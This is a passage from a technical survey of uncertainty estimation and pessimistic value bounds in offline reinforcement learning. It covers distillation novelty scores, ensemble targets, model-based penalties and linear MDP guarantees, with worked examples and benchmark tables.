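The theorems assume infinitely wide networks, a fixed dataset, and training on the whole dataset in infinitesimal steps. Zanger and colleagues compared 512 networks with one 512-output distillation network, all trained on ten three-dimensional points. The two uncertainty measures became closer as the networks got wider. It is an open question how well the result holds for practical networks, which learn features.

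These results justify using distillation in place of an ensemble to save compute, but they do not show how large the error in a value estimate is. Like the ensemble variance, the distillation error does not depend on the labels in this limit, so it also vanishes after training on a single coin flip. The Bayesian version avoids this only if the user adds a noise variance. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* showed earlier that estimates from fitting random networks never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method. They are "conservative" relative to that posterior, which may itself be overconfident in a given environment.

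A score that vanishes after one visit also cannot distinguish one visit from 10,000. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, respond by adding noise on purpose. They use several random targets and draw one of them afresh each time an input occurs. After n occurrences, the best prediction f is the average of n draws. If μ is the mean of the targets' outputs at that input and B is the mean of their squares, then

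(f² − μ²)/(B − μ²)

is an unbiased estimate of 1/n. It can be very noisy for small n. With two targets whose outputs are −1 and 1, an input seen twice gets an estimate of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and 0 would mean infinitely many visits. In a test against known visit frequencies, the combined score came closer to 1/√n than ordinary distillation did, roughly halving the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.095 to 0.048. But the formula assumes that the network learns a separate average for each input. A network that generalises will mix the draws of similar inputs, so the result is again a pseudo-count with its own idea of similarity.

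### Likelihoods that favour foreign images

A generative model trained on the dataset gives a density for any input. A low density is an unreliable test for unfamiliar inputs, because they can also get high densities. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's analysis indicates that one type of model would do this whatever its parameter values.

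Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the inputs with the highest density may be unlike typical ones. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at zero, but nearly all samples lie about 32 away from zero. The log density at zero is 500 above the average for samples, or 22 standard deviations of the samples' log density. If each coordinate were a pixel, the most likely image would be a uniform grey that the model practically never generates. Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and it caught several of the known failures.

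Others blamed the simplicity of the foreign images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihoods fall as images become more complex, and that correcting for complexity gave a detector that matched the best of its time. *Resultant* (2024) objects that complexity cannot explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and says the fundamental reasons remain unresolved. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained models mostly detected foreign images better than fully trained ones, so fitting the density better can make detection worse. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of existing fixes and proposes another.

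Even a perfectly estimated density is unsuitable for a bound because it measures the share of the data near an input, not the amount. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, that share stays the same, but the sampling error shrinks by a factor of ten. Density also depends on the scale used for the input. If doses are spread evenly between 1 and 100 mg, the density is the same at both ends, but on a logarithmic scale the same data have a density 100 times as high at 100 mg as at 1 mg.

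Some offline methods use a generative model's reconstruction error instead. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a version that learns to reproduce the dataset's actions and treats an action as unfamiliar if the model reproduces it badly. This avoids comparing densities, but the score still has no link to the error in a value estimate.

### Distances between features

Deterministic methods need only one pass through one network. They compute the network's internal features for an input, then measure either the distance to the nearest training features or the density of training features around them. Like a Bayesian last layer, they fail if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. Suppose a hospital's records cover patients up to age 60, and age made no difference to a drug's effect among them. The network may drop age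 from its features and give a patient of 90 the same features as the patients of 40, so the measured distance is zero.

Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent it. It limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. In a residual layer, which computes h(x) = x + g(x), suppose that g multiplies distances by at most c, with c < 1. Then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

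and different inputs always keep different features. The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With ten such layers and c = 0.9, the features' distance can be anything from a ten-billionth of the input distance to 613 times it. A smaller c keeps the features closer to the original distances, but for camera images those distances are a poor guide to value.

### From distance to error

A distance yields a bound if the true backup cannot change too quickly, as in the example of the 110 mg dose. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Let D be the distance from a new input to the nearest data point, and let e be a valid bound on the error there. If we use the estimate from that data point for the new input as well,

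error ≤ e + L × D

For the network's own output at the new input, we must add the difference between its outputs at the two inputs, which is easy to compute.

Suppose values lie between 0 and 100, the estimated backup at the nearest data point is 60, e is 2 and D is 0.5. With L = 10, the error is at most 7, so the true backup is at least 53. With L = 200, the error could be as large as 102, so the lower bound is 0. The dataset and the novelty score are the same in both cases.

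L is unknown in practical problems. If the true backups at two data points 0.4 apart differ by 8, then L is at least 20, but it could be larger between or beyond the data points, however many pairs we check. There may be no finite L where a small change decides whether a robot's foot lands on a step or misses it. Even at D = 0, the error e from noisy data remains.

The choice of distance matters as much. In a greyscale game image of 84×84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, a key that changes 20 pixels from 0 to 1 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of √20, or about 4.5. If having the key raises the value by 90, L must be at least 20. Making the whole screen brighter by 0.1, which changes nothing in the game, moves the image by 8.4. The formula then allows an error of at least 169, so the bound is vacuous. A distance unaffected by overall brightness, with a separate coordinate for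 the key, would solve this, but choosing it requires knowing what matters for value. Features that map inputs with different backups to the same point are worse, because no finite L is then large enough.

A novelty score could stand in for distance from the data if it were reliably high far from the data. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) define such a condition in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. The score must stay below one threshold within a certain distance of the data, and above a higher threshold beyond some larger distance R. Any input that scores below the higher threshold is then within R of a data point, and its error is at most e + L × R. But they offer the condition as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee, and ordinary distillation failed it in their test. When the training data formed a ring, scores in the empty middle were as low as on the ring,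 because the predictor had extrapolated the target correctly across the gap.

Their remedy is a target made of random waves, √2 cos(ω·x + b), with a bandwidth that sets how far apart two inputs must be before the target's values become unrelated. A small bandwidth makes noise look like novelty. If an observation has ten noisy coordinates, each with a standard deviation of half the bandwidth, the target's values for two observations of the same state have an average correlation of only 0.13.

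### Distillation penalties in offline learning

In offline learning, one subtracts a multiple of the score from the value so that the policy avoids unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues had found that random network distillation distinguished familiar from unfamiliar actions too poorly for this purpose. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on a simulated walking robot and found that distillation separated the dataset's actions from random ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they could find in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, but the settings behind the published result were missing.

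The penalty still led to poor policies at first, even though the score ranked actions well. The network that chooses actions follows the slope of the score to find familiar actions, and with the usual design this slope was too irregular to follow. Letting the state scale and shift the target network's hidden units solved the problem by making the slope smooth.

The table gives average returns on standard simulated tasks, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. ReBRAC keeps the policy close to the dataset's actions and uses no novelty score.

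| Method | Robot locomotion | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| ReBRAC | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| Distillation, as Nikulin and colleagues report it | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| The same method, as Jeong and colleagues list it | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Several random targets (Yang and colleagues) | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Random waves as target (Jeong and colleagues) | 87.8 | 76.6 |

For locomotion, the novelty penalties do slightly better than staying close to the data, and Nikulin and colleagues matched the performance of ensembles that can need dozens or hundreds of networks. In the mazes, the penalties do no better than ReBRAC, and the two averages for the same distillation method differ by more than 15 points. Maze results also vary widely between runs. In one maze, Nikulin and colleagues report an average of 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 over four runs.

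Jeong and colleagues chose both the bandwidth and the multiplier separately for each dataset. They later found that choosing the bandwidth from a half, a third or a fifth of the median distance between records was enough to match the best value found by search on all 17 of their locomotion datasets. A half alone was enough on only ten. The size of such a penalty reflects which settings produced high returns rather than how large the errors in the values were.

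## Carrying an uncertainty estimate through the Bellman backup

A value network learns from targets that contain its own predictions for the next state. An uncertainty estimate for a single prediction must therefore pass through repeated backups before it becomes a bound on value. Errors in the estimate also pass through, and some popular algorithms combine uncertainty estimates with backups in a way that can turn a penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

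### Penalties and ensemble targets

One approach subtracts an explicit penalty. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), with a′ the policy's action in s′, the target for Q(s,a) is

y = r + γQ(s′,a′) − αu(s,a)

Buckman et al. and Jin et al. analysed rules of this kind. For finite problems, Chen et al. described LCB-Q, which processes the records one at a time and subtracts a penalty in every update.

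The alternative is to train N value networks and use a low value from among their predictions. This can be the minimum,

y = r + γ min_j Q_j(s′,a′)

or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation,

y = r + γ [ mean_j Q_j(s′,a′) − β × sd_j Q_j(s′,a′) ]

The minimum of two networks is common well beyond offline learning, as Che notes. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, point out that the two ensemble targets are nearly the same. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the minimum of N of them is on average about

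mean − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) × sd

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The multiple is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks normally makes an estimate more precise, but here it also makes the target more pessimistic.

An ensemble target and an explicit penalty cover different errors. The Bellman uncertainty function u(s,a) has to cover the whole error of the backup at (s,a), including luck in the recorded reward and next state. The ensemble target subtracts only the disagreement about the next pair, (s′,a′). The bandit with 1,000 actions has no next state, so the target for a bad action that got lucky is its reward of 1. All the networks learn this value, so choosing actions by the networks' lowest prediction doesn't help either.

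### How errors add up along a chain

In a chain of two states, an agent collects a reward in state 1, moves to state 2, collects another reward and stops. If γ = 0.99 and each empirical backup is too high by 1, the estimate is too high by 1 in state 2 and by 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 in state 1. A penalty of 1 at each backup would cancel both errors exactly. The table shows what happens when the penalty is 20% too small or too large, and extends the chain to 100 states.

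| Length of chain | Error in the first state, no penalty | Penalty of 0.8 | Penalty of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 12.7 | −12.7 |

A positive number in the last two columns means the supposed lower bound is above the true value. An error of 0.2 in the penalty, which might go unnoticed in a test of single backups, becomes an error of 12.7 in the value.

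Here all the errors have the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel, and then adding up penalties is wasteful. If the two backups have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the value in state 1 has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.99²) = 1.41, whereas the sum of the two is 1.99. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, therefore pass variances through the backup. For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, their uncertainty Bellman equation is

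U(s,a) = ν(s,a) + E[ U(s′,a′) ]

where ν is a local uncertainty and the expectation uses the average transition probabilities under the posterior. They prove that U is at least the posterior variance of the policy's value, provided that mean rewards lie in a known range and the agent never revisits a state within an episode. (Treating the same state at different steps as different states satisfies the second condition.)

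One example compares an action that gives a single random reward with another that leads down a chain of H states. Each state in the chain gives a reward with 1/H of the single reward's variance, so the two actions have equally uncertain values. Summing standard deviations makes the chain look √H times as uncertain as it is. With H = 10, an agent that used these sums to guide exploration took much longer to discover that the single reward was better.

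The bound on the variance can still be very loose, because the local term allows for the largest possible difference in value between next states:

ν(s,a) = var(mean reward) + Q_max² Σ var(P(s′|s,a)) / E(P(s′|s,a))

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, rewards are known and lie between −1 and 1, and every action leads to one of two states. After about 100 observations of each action, ν is roughly 100² × 1/100 = 100. Adding this over 100 steps gives a variance of 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100, for a value that already has to lie between −100 and 100. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) says that the exact bound is too loose in most cases and that users of the method choose its constant heuristically.

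*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives a different local term that makes the solution equal the posterior variance. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that this term is never larger than the one in an upper bound from 2020. Even an exact posterior variance yields only a credible bound, and it does not determine the shape of the posterior. A 95% lower bound lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean if the posterior is normal, but must lie 4.36 below it to hold for every distribution.

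### How a pessimistic target can raise an estimate

Lowering one target can raise a neural network's prediction at another input, which can never happen to another entry in a table. For example, a model that fits a straight line through the origin to a target of 1 at x = 1 predicts −0.8 at x = −0.8. Lowering the target to 0 and refitting raises that prediction to 0.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this undermines a popular design, in which all members of an ensemble train towards one shared pessimistic target. They compare it with independent targets, where member j learns from its own prediction,

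y_j = r + γQ_j(s′,a′)

and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only when it uses the finished value estimates.

A linear model with four weights shows the difference. Its initial weights are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The dataset has two records, both with a reward of 0.

| Record | Inputs for (s,a) | Inputs for (s′,a′) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.8, 1, 0) |
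| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Training changes only the first two weights, w₁ and w₂. At the next pair of record B, the members predict 2w₄, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the shared target for B is 0.99 × (0 − 2) = −1.98, so training sets w₂ to −1.98 in every member. At the next pair of record A, the members then predict −0.8 × (−1.98) + w₃, which has mean 1.58 and standard deviation 1. The "lower bound" there is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58, which is higher than the ensemble's average would have been without pessimism, 0.

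With independent targets, each member sets w₂ to 1.98 times its own w₄. Its prediction at the next pair of A is then −1.58w₄ + w₃, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.87, so the lower bound is −1.87. The weight of −0.8 changes the sign of each member's deviation, but this sign change does not affect the standard deviation. The shared target includes the standard deviation as a penalty before the weight is applied, so the negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus.

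Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result in the wide-network limit. Let C hold the weights that regression on the dataset gives each record when predicting at the next pairs, and let M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … be the effect of repeated backups. If d is a member's deviation from the mean before any backups, the penalties are

independent targets: √E[(Md)²]

shared targets: M √E[d²]

The penalty for independent targets cannot be negative. The one for shared targets can be, because M may have negative entries.

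To see how easily this happens, they generated small random datasets of five episodes with five steps each. States and actions were vectors of 30 random numbers, rewards were random, and the model was linear with γ = 0.5. They repeated this 1,000 times and excluded runs in which the backups might diverge. In 221 runs, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one state-action pair. The effect can therefore occur without a contrived example, but the count doesn't measure how large the bonuses were or how often they occur in practical problems.

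Independent targets guarantee only that the result is below the ensemble's mean. If the mean is too high by 50 and the standard deviation is 2, the bound is still too high by 48. Like the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble, the penalty contains no reward terms, so in this limit it does not depend on how noisy the rewards are.

The resulting algorithm, MSG, trains separate networks with independent targets and chooses actions by the mean of their value estimates minus four or eight standard deviations. On some tasks it also lowers its value estimates for actions outside the dataset. The table gives scores for a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze in D4RL, the standard benchmark for offline learning. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. IQL, the best earlier method, avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset.

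| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Shared targets failed completely in these mazes with either number of networks, though the code differed from MSG's by only two lines. In the easier locomotion tasks, a shared minimum over four networks did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks the shared minimum's scores fell considerably on 7 of 12 datasets.

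### SAC-N and EDAC

A year earlier, An and colleagues had obtained very good locomotion results with a shared minimum. Their SAC-N extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that alternates between training value networks and training a policy to choose actions with high estimated values. The only change for offline data is to use N value networks instead of the usual two. Raising N was enough to beat Conservative Q-Learning by a wide margin on several types of task. The conflict with the later result for 64 networks suggests that whether a shared minimum works depends on other details of the algorithm.

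SAC-N sometimes needed a great many networks, up to 500 for one dataset of a hopping robot. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the networks' predictions. Suppose that all the networks agree at an action in the dataset, and that their slopes there have length 1. If every two slopes have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, then in some direction the variance at a distance k from the action is at most

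k²ε(N − 1) / (N|A|)

where |A| is the number of coordinates of an action. When the slopes nearly coincide, the networks therefore agree on some actions outside the dataset, and the minimum hardly penalises them. With more networks, the minimum penalises the remaining disagreement more heavily.

The paper's second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that makes the networks' slopes differ more, which reduced the number of networks needed to about a tenth. This makes sense for avoiding unfamiliar actions. But the spread of the networks' estimates depends on the strength of the added term as well as on the data, so it is harder to interpret as uncertainty about a value.

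### Penalties from a learned model

Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and the reward, and then train the policy on simulated experience. *MOPO* (2020) penalises the reward inside the simulation:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

A theorem justifies subtracting λu from every reward. Let G(s,a) be the difference between the policy's expected next value under the learned dynamics and under the true ones. The policy's true return is at least its return in the simulation with γ|G(s,a)| subtracted from every reward. If λu is at least γ|G(s,a)| everywhere, the simulated return with λu subtracted instead is also a lower bound on the true return. *MOPO* also proves that the learned policy does at least nearly as well as every policy that stays where u is small. Both results assume a valid u, which is difficult to obtain.

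*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An unknown pair gives a reward of −κ and leads to a state called HALT, so the policy learns to avoid such pairs. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a pair is unknown if the learned dynamics are too far from the true ones.

Neither MOPO nor MOReL can measure how far its learned model is from the true dynamics, so both use an ensemble of models instead. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as using heuristics in place of an upper bound on the error. MOPO uses the largest noise level that any model predicts, which is nominally aleatoric uncertainty, and MOReL uses the largest difference between two models' predictions.

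In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested how well such penalties track the true error of the dynamics model. In one test, the models predicted transitions from datasets that other policies had collected. The other test was closer to what a policy search does. They trained policies in the simulation without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the simulation overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the real environment. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error.

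| Penalty | Cheetah, other data | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

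The standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise, did best. The other two simple penalties did almost as well, and the two based on full probability distributions did poorly. For the cheetah, all the good penalties did worse when a policy exploited the model. In the tests with exploiting policies, the standard deviation's linear correlations with the error were only 0.52 and 0.55, so a straight-line fit would leave about 70% of the variation unexplained.

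The penalties also identified large errors better than they identified inputs far from the dataset. A model can predict accurately at an unfamiliar input. A low penalty is then correct, although a novelty score would penalise that input.

Later methods keep the same structure. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) averages over the k most pessimistic models in an ensemble, with more weight on the worst, and proves that the value estimate never falls as k rises. So k controls the amount of pessimism, but the theorem doesn't show which k would give a valid bound.

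### Uncertainty sets and cheaper ensembles

Taking an ensemble's minimum separately for each action can produce a set of values that no single network predicts. Suppose one network gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. A policy that picks each action with equal probability is worth 0.5 under both networks, but the separate minima give it a value of 0.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering all the actions in a state together. Their target is the policy's lowest average value over a set of plausible value vectors, plus a term that rewards varied actions. SAC-N corresponds to using the smallest box around the ensemble members' predictions as that set. Using the smallest convex set instead gives 0.5 in the example, and the set can also be an ellipsoid fitted to the predictions' mean and covariance.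 Chenreddy and Delage report that their method is more robust than ensemble baselines, including on data from cautious or reckless policies that rarely try some actions.

The ellipsoid can cover a chosen share of the network's sampled predictions, such as 95%, but the probability that it contains the true values may differ. Chenreddy and Delage also note that their training loss permits a solution in which all the samples collapse to a single value. The loss pulls every sample towards the same target, so only early stopping, a prior or some other constraint keeps the samples spread out.

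Others have worked on the cost of ensembles. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, store one shared weight matrix W per layer and two vectors for each member. Member k uses the matrix

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the shared matrix has 65,536 entries and each member adds only 512. A thousand training steps took 17.8 seconds, compared with 103 for PBRL, an ensemble method with separate networks.

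They report these averages over 15 locomotion datasets:

| Method | Source of pessimism | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty in a learned model | 53.3 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | Lower values for actions outside the data | 67.4 |
| EDAC with 10 networks | Minimum of diversified networks | 71.2 |
| PBRL | Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 74.4 |
| Rank-one ensemble | Minimum of 2 to 20 members | 83.6 |

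The comparison did not include mazes, where Ghasemipour and colleagues had found another rank-one ensemble unreliable, with most settings failing. Despite the warning about shared targets, the rank-one method returns to a shared minimum as its target. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) in effect does the same, training ten value networks towards one target with a penalty for their disagreement.

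### A random prior inside the Bellman target

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (September 2026) study the same problem for agents that explore. Their method, DEVOTE, builds on epistemic neural networks. Each network here is the sum of a trainable network f(s,a,z) and a fixed random function g(s,a,z), where z is the random index.

They first examined ordinary regression, with training points in three narrow clusters. Between the clusters, both a bootstrap ensemble and a network with the usual random prior gave wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The usual prior is a small random network of rectified linear units, whose output is nearly a straight line over the range of the data. When training cancels that line at the clusters, it also cancels most of it between them. A prior made of random cosine waves, like the distillation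 target of Jeong and colleagues, varies more, so its spread remains between the clusters. The designer chooses its length scale, which corresponds to the bandwidth of Jeong and colleagues' target.

On eight standard regression datasets, the cosine prior was better than the usual prior and the bootstrap ensemble at recognising inputs that fell in a gap in the training data and on which the network made large errors. It scored 0.84, against 0.75 for the usual prior and 0.73 for the bootstrap ensemble, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But its spread was a worse guide to the size of errors than the bootstrap ensemble's. The average correlation between spread and error was at most 0.19 for the cosine prior and highest for the bootstrap ensemble, at 0.30.

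The prior causes a different problem inside a Bellman backup. Since Q = f + g, the trainable part f has to learn from the altered reward

r + γg(s′,a′,z) − g(s,a,z)

This would be harmless with exact backups. The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory except for −g at the start, so f would learn the true value minus g, and adding g back would recover the true value. But a real network fits each target only approximately, and its errors enter the next target. If g has a standard deviation of 1 and its values at the two pairs are uncorrelated, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which may be far larger than the rewards.

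Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore split f into three networks with separate losses:

| Network | Learns to predict | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Base, b(s,a) | r + γb(s′,a′) | The value itself |
| Corrector, c(s,a,z) | −g(s,a,z) | Cancels the prior on the data |
| Residual, h(s,a,z) | γ(h + c + g)(s′,a′,z) | Carries what is left back through time |

The sum b + h + c + g is the value estimate. With a flexible enough model and exact fitting, each update gives the same sum as ordinary training, but the separate losses keep the random function out of the base network's targets. They also give the uncertainty, h + c + g, a clear meaning. It is the discounted sum, along the policy's path, of the leftovers c + g, which are near zero where data are plentiful.

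To test this, they fixed a policy, trained only the value networks and compared the results with average returns from simulation. In a pole swing-up task, the separated loss improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between spread and error at every length scale. In a running-cheetah task, it improved both only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Ordinary training overestimated values most at short length scales, which fits the explanation because g differs more between successive pairs at those scales. Both methods predicted values badly in parts of the sparsely visited regions.

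The separation is a drawback for anyone who needs a bound. The corrector and the residual network do not use the rewards, so the spread is a discounted sum of novelty and does not reflect reward noise. For example, the corrector can cancel the prior completely after a single coin flip. Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not present their uncertainty bands as calibrated intervals and claim no guarantee. The method is for exploration, where it reached more new states than its rivals in two of three environments and matched the best of them in the third.

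### What benchmark scores show

A good score shows that the algorithm chose good actions, but not whether its bounds are valid or tight. An algorithm can choose good actions even when its lower bounds are too high, as the credible bounds in the bandit showed. It can also do so when they are too low. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that training a network on pessimistic values can yield an optimal policy with high probability, however pessimistic the values are, if the best actions keep a large enough lead over the others.

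The size of the penalty is usually a free parameter. When Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO-style penalties separately for 12 locomotion datasets, the best values of the weight λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the type of penalty and the number of models also varied. The original MOPO experiments used only 1 and 5. Tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2, about the same as the 64.4 reported for MOReL on a newer version of the data. On one hopper dataset, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The theorem behind MOPO requires the penalty to be at least γ|G|, so its weight can't be chosen by performance.

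The other methods have similar settings. Under a normal distribution, MSG's four or eight standard deviations would correspond to failure rates of about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10¹⁵, but nobody has proposed that its bounds are that reliable. Ghasemipour and colleagues advise starting with a strong penalty and then checking whether a weaker one gives better policies. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of ensemble members by random search, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale of their prior by how well the agent explored. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* multiplies its penalty by 0.5 on most tasks and by 0 on a maze with a humanoid robot, which makes the ensemble target a plain average there. *UNIQ* (2026) describes its target as a lower confidence bound, but it too subtracts a multiple of ensemble disagreement.

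Scores after such tuning are good evidence that the caution is useful, and some of it carries over between tasks. Lu and colleagues used one setting for all 12 datasets, which adjusted λ automatically during training, and still averaged 49.0, or 43% more than MOPO with its own tuning. But a weight that gives high returns does not necessarily give the right coverage, and choosing it by running policies requires access to the environment, which offline learning rules out.

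Anyone who can run the policies can get a valid bound more directly. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and we run the policies from ten candidate settings 100 times each. By Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting 0.16 from each average gives ten lower bounds that hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so we can pick the highest. This requires no uncertainty estimate from a network. Without such runs, these methods offer no way to tell which λ between 0.21 and 39 would make the bound hold.

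## Using neural methods whose bounds are proved

A theorem can determine the size of a penalty without trial runs if its assumptions hold. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues found no uncertainty technique for neural networks that was backed by such a theorem. Several such techniques have appeared since, and most build on a result for linear models that is simple enough to compute by hand.

### The penalty in linear models

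Jin and colleagues prove a complete guarantee for linear Markov decision processes. Each state-action pair there has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s,a), with length at most 1. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and so is the probability of each next state, although the weights are unknown. The true backup of any function is then also a weighted sum of the features, so the algorithm can estimate it by linear regression, with a small penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. From this estimate it subtracts

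Γ(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), where Λ = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the records from the current step, one from each of K episodes. Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, and β converts the square root into units of value. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem sets λ = 1 and

β = c d H √( log(2dHK/δ) )

where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

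In an example with two features and H = 100, 9,999 records at each step have the features (1, 0) and 99 have (0, 1), so Λ is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 100. If c were 1 and δ = 0.05, β would be 853.

| Features of the pair | Records at each step | Square root | Penalty if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9,999 | 0.01 | 8.5 |
| (0, 1) | 99 | 0.10 | 85 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | 43 |

The third pair never occurs in the data, yet its penalty is smaller than the second pair's. Under the linear assumption, its expected reward and next-state distribution are the averages of those for the other two pairs. If all the records had the features (0.5, 0.5) instead, the square root at (1, 0) would stay at 0.71 no matter how many records there were, because they would provide information only about the sum of the two weights.

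By the theorem, Γ is a valid uncertainty quantifier no matter which pairs the dataset contains. Later episodes may depend on earlier ones, which Buckman and colleagues rule out by assuming independence.

The reward at the last step is at most 1, so subtracting 8.5 and cutting off at 0 leaves an estimate of 0. The target one step earlier is then also at most 1, so that estimate is 0 too, and this repeats back to the first step. With c = 1, the estimate at (1, 0) can rise above 0 only after about 900,000 episodes. Reducing the total penalty to 10 for a policy that always stays at (1, 0) takes about 110 million episodes.

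Some of this penalty is unnecessary. If every pair has its own feature, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 1/(n+1) for a pair with n visits, and the penalty is the count-based one multiplied by d, which is 256 on the 8×8 grid. In *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) report that Jin and colleagues' regret bound is larger than the best possible one by a factor of dH. Their method gives less weight to records whose next value varies a lot and comes close to the best possible bound, but it requires data that include every direction of the feature space.

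### When disagreement equals the linear penalty

An ensemble can estimate √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) without computing Λ. In a linear model, the members of Osband and colleagues' anchored ensemble are exact draws from the posterior, so the standard deviation of their predictions is σ times this square root, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this connection to justify their ensemble method, PBRL. They claim that in linear problems, multiplying the disagreement among bootstrapped value functions by a suitable β gives an estimate of the penalty. In *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) prove that the posterior standard deviation is exactly √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) if the prior is standard normal and the noise variance is 1.

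Yu and colleagues prove that the error is at most τ times this standard deviation, where τ grows as H√d log(H/δ) with an unstated constant. This does not support their statement that the standard deviation is a valid uncertainty quantifier by itself. If the constant were 1, τ would be about 1,070 in the two-feature example. A noise variance of 1 is also far too small for targets between 0 and 100, whose standard deviation can reach 50.

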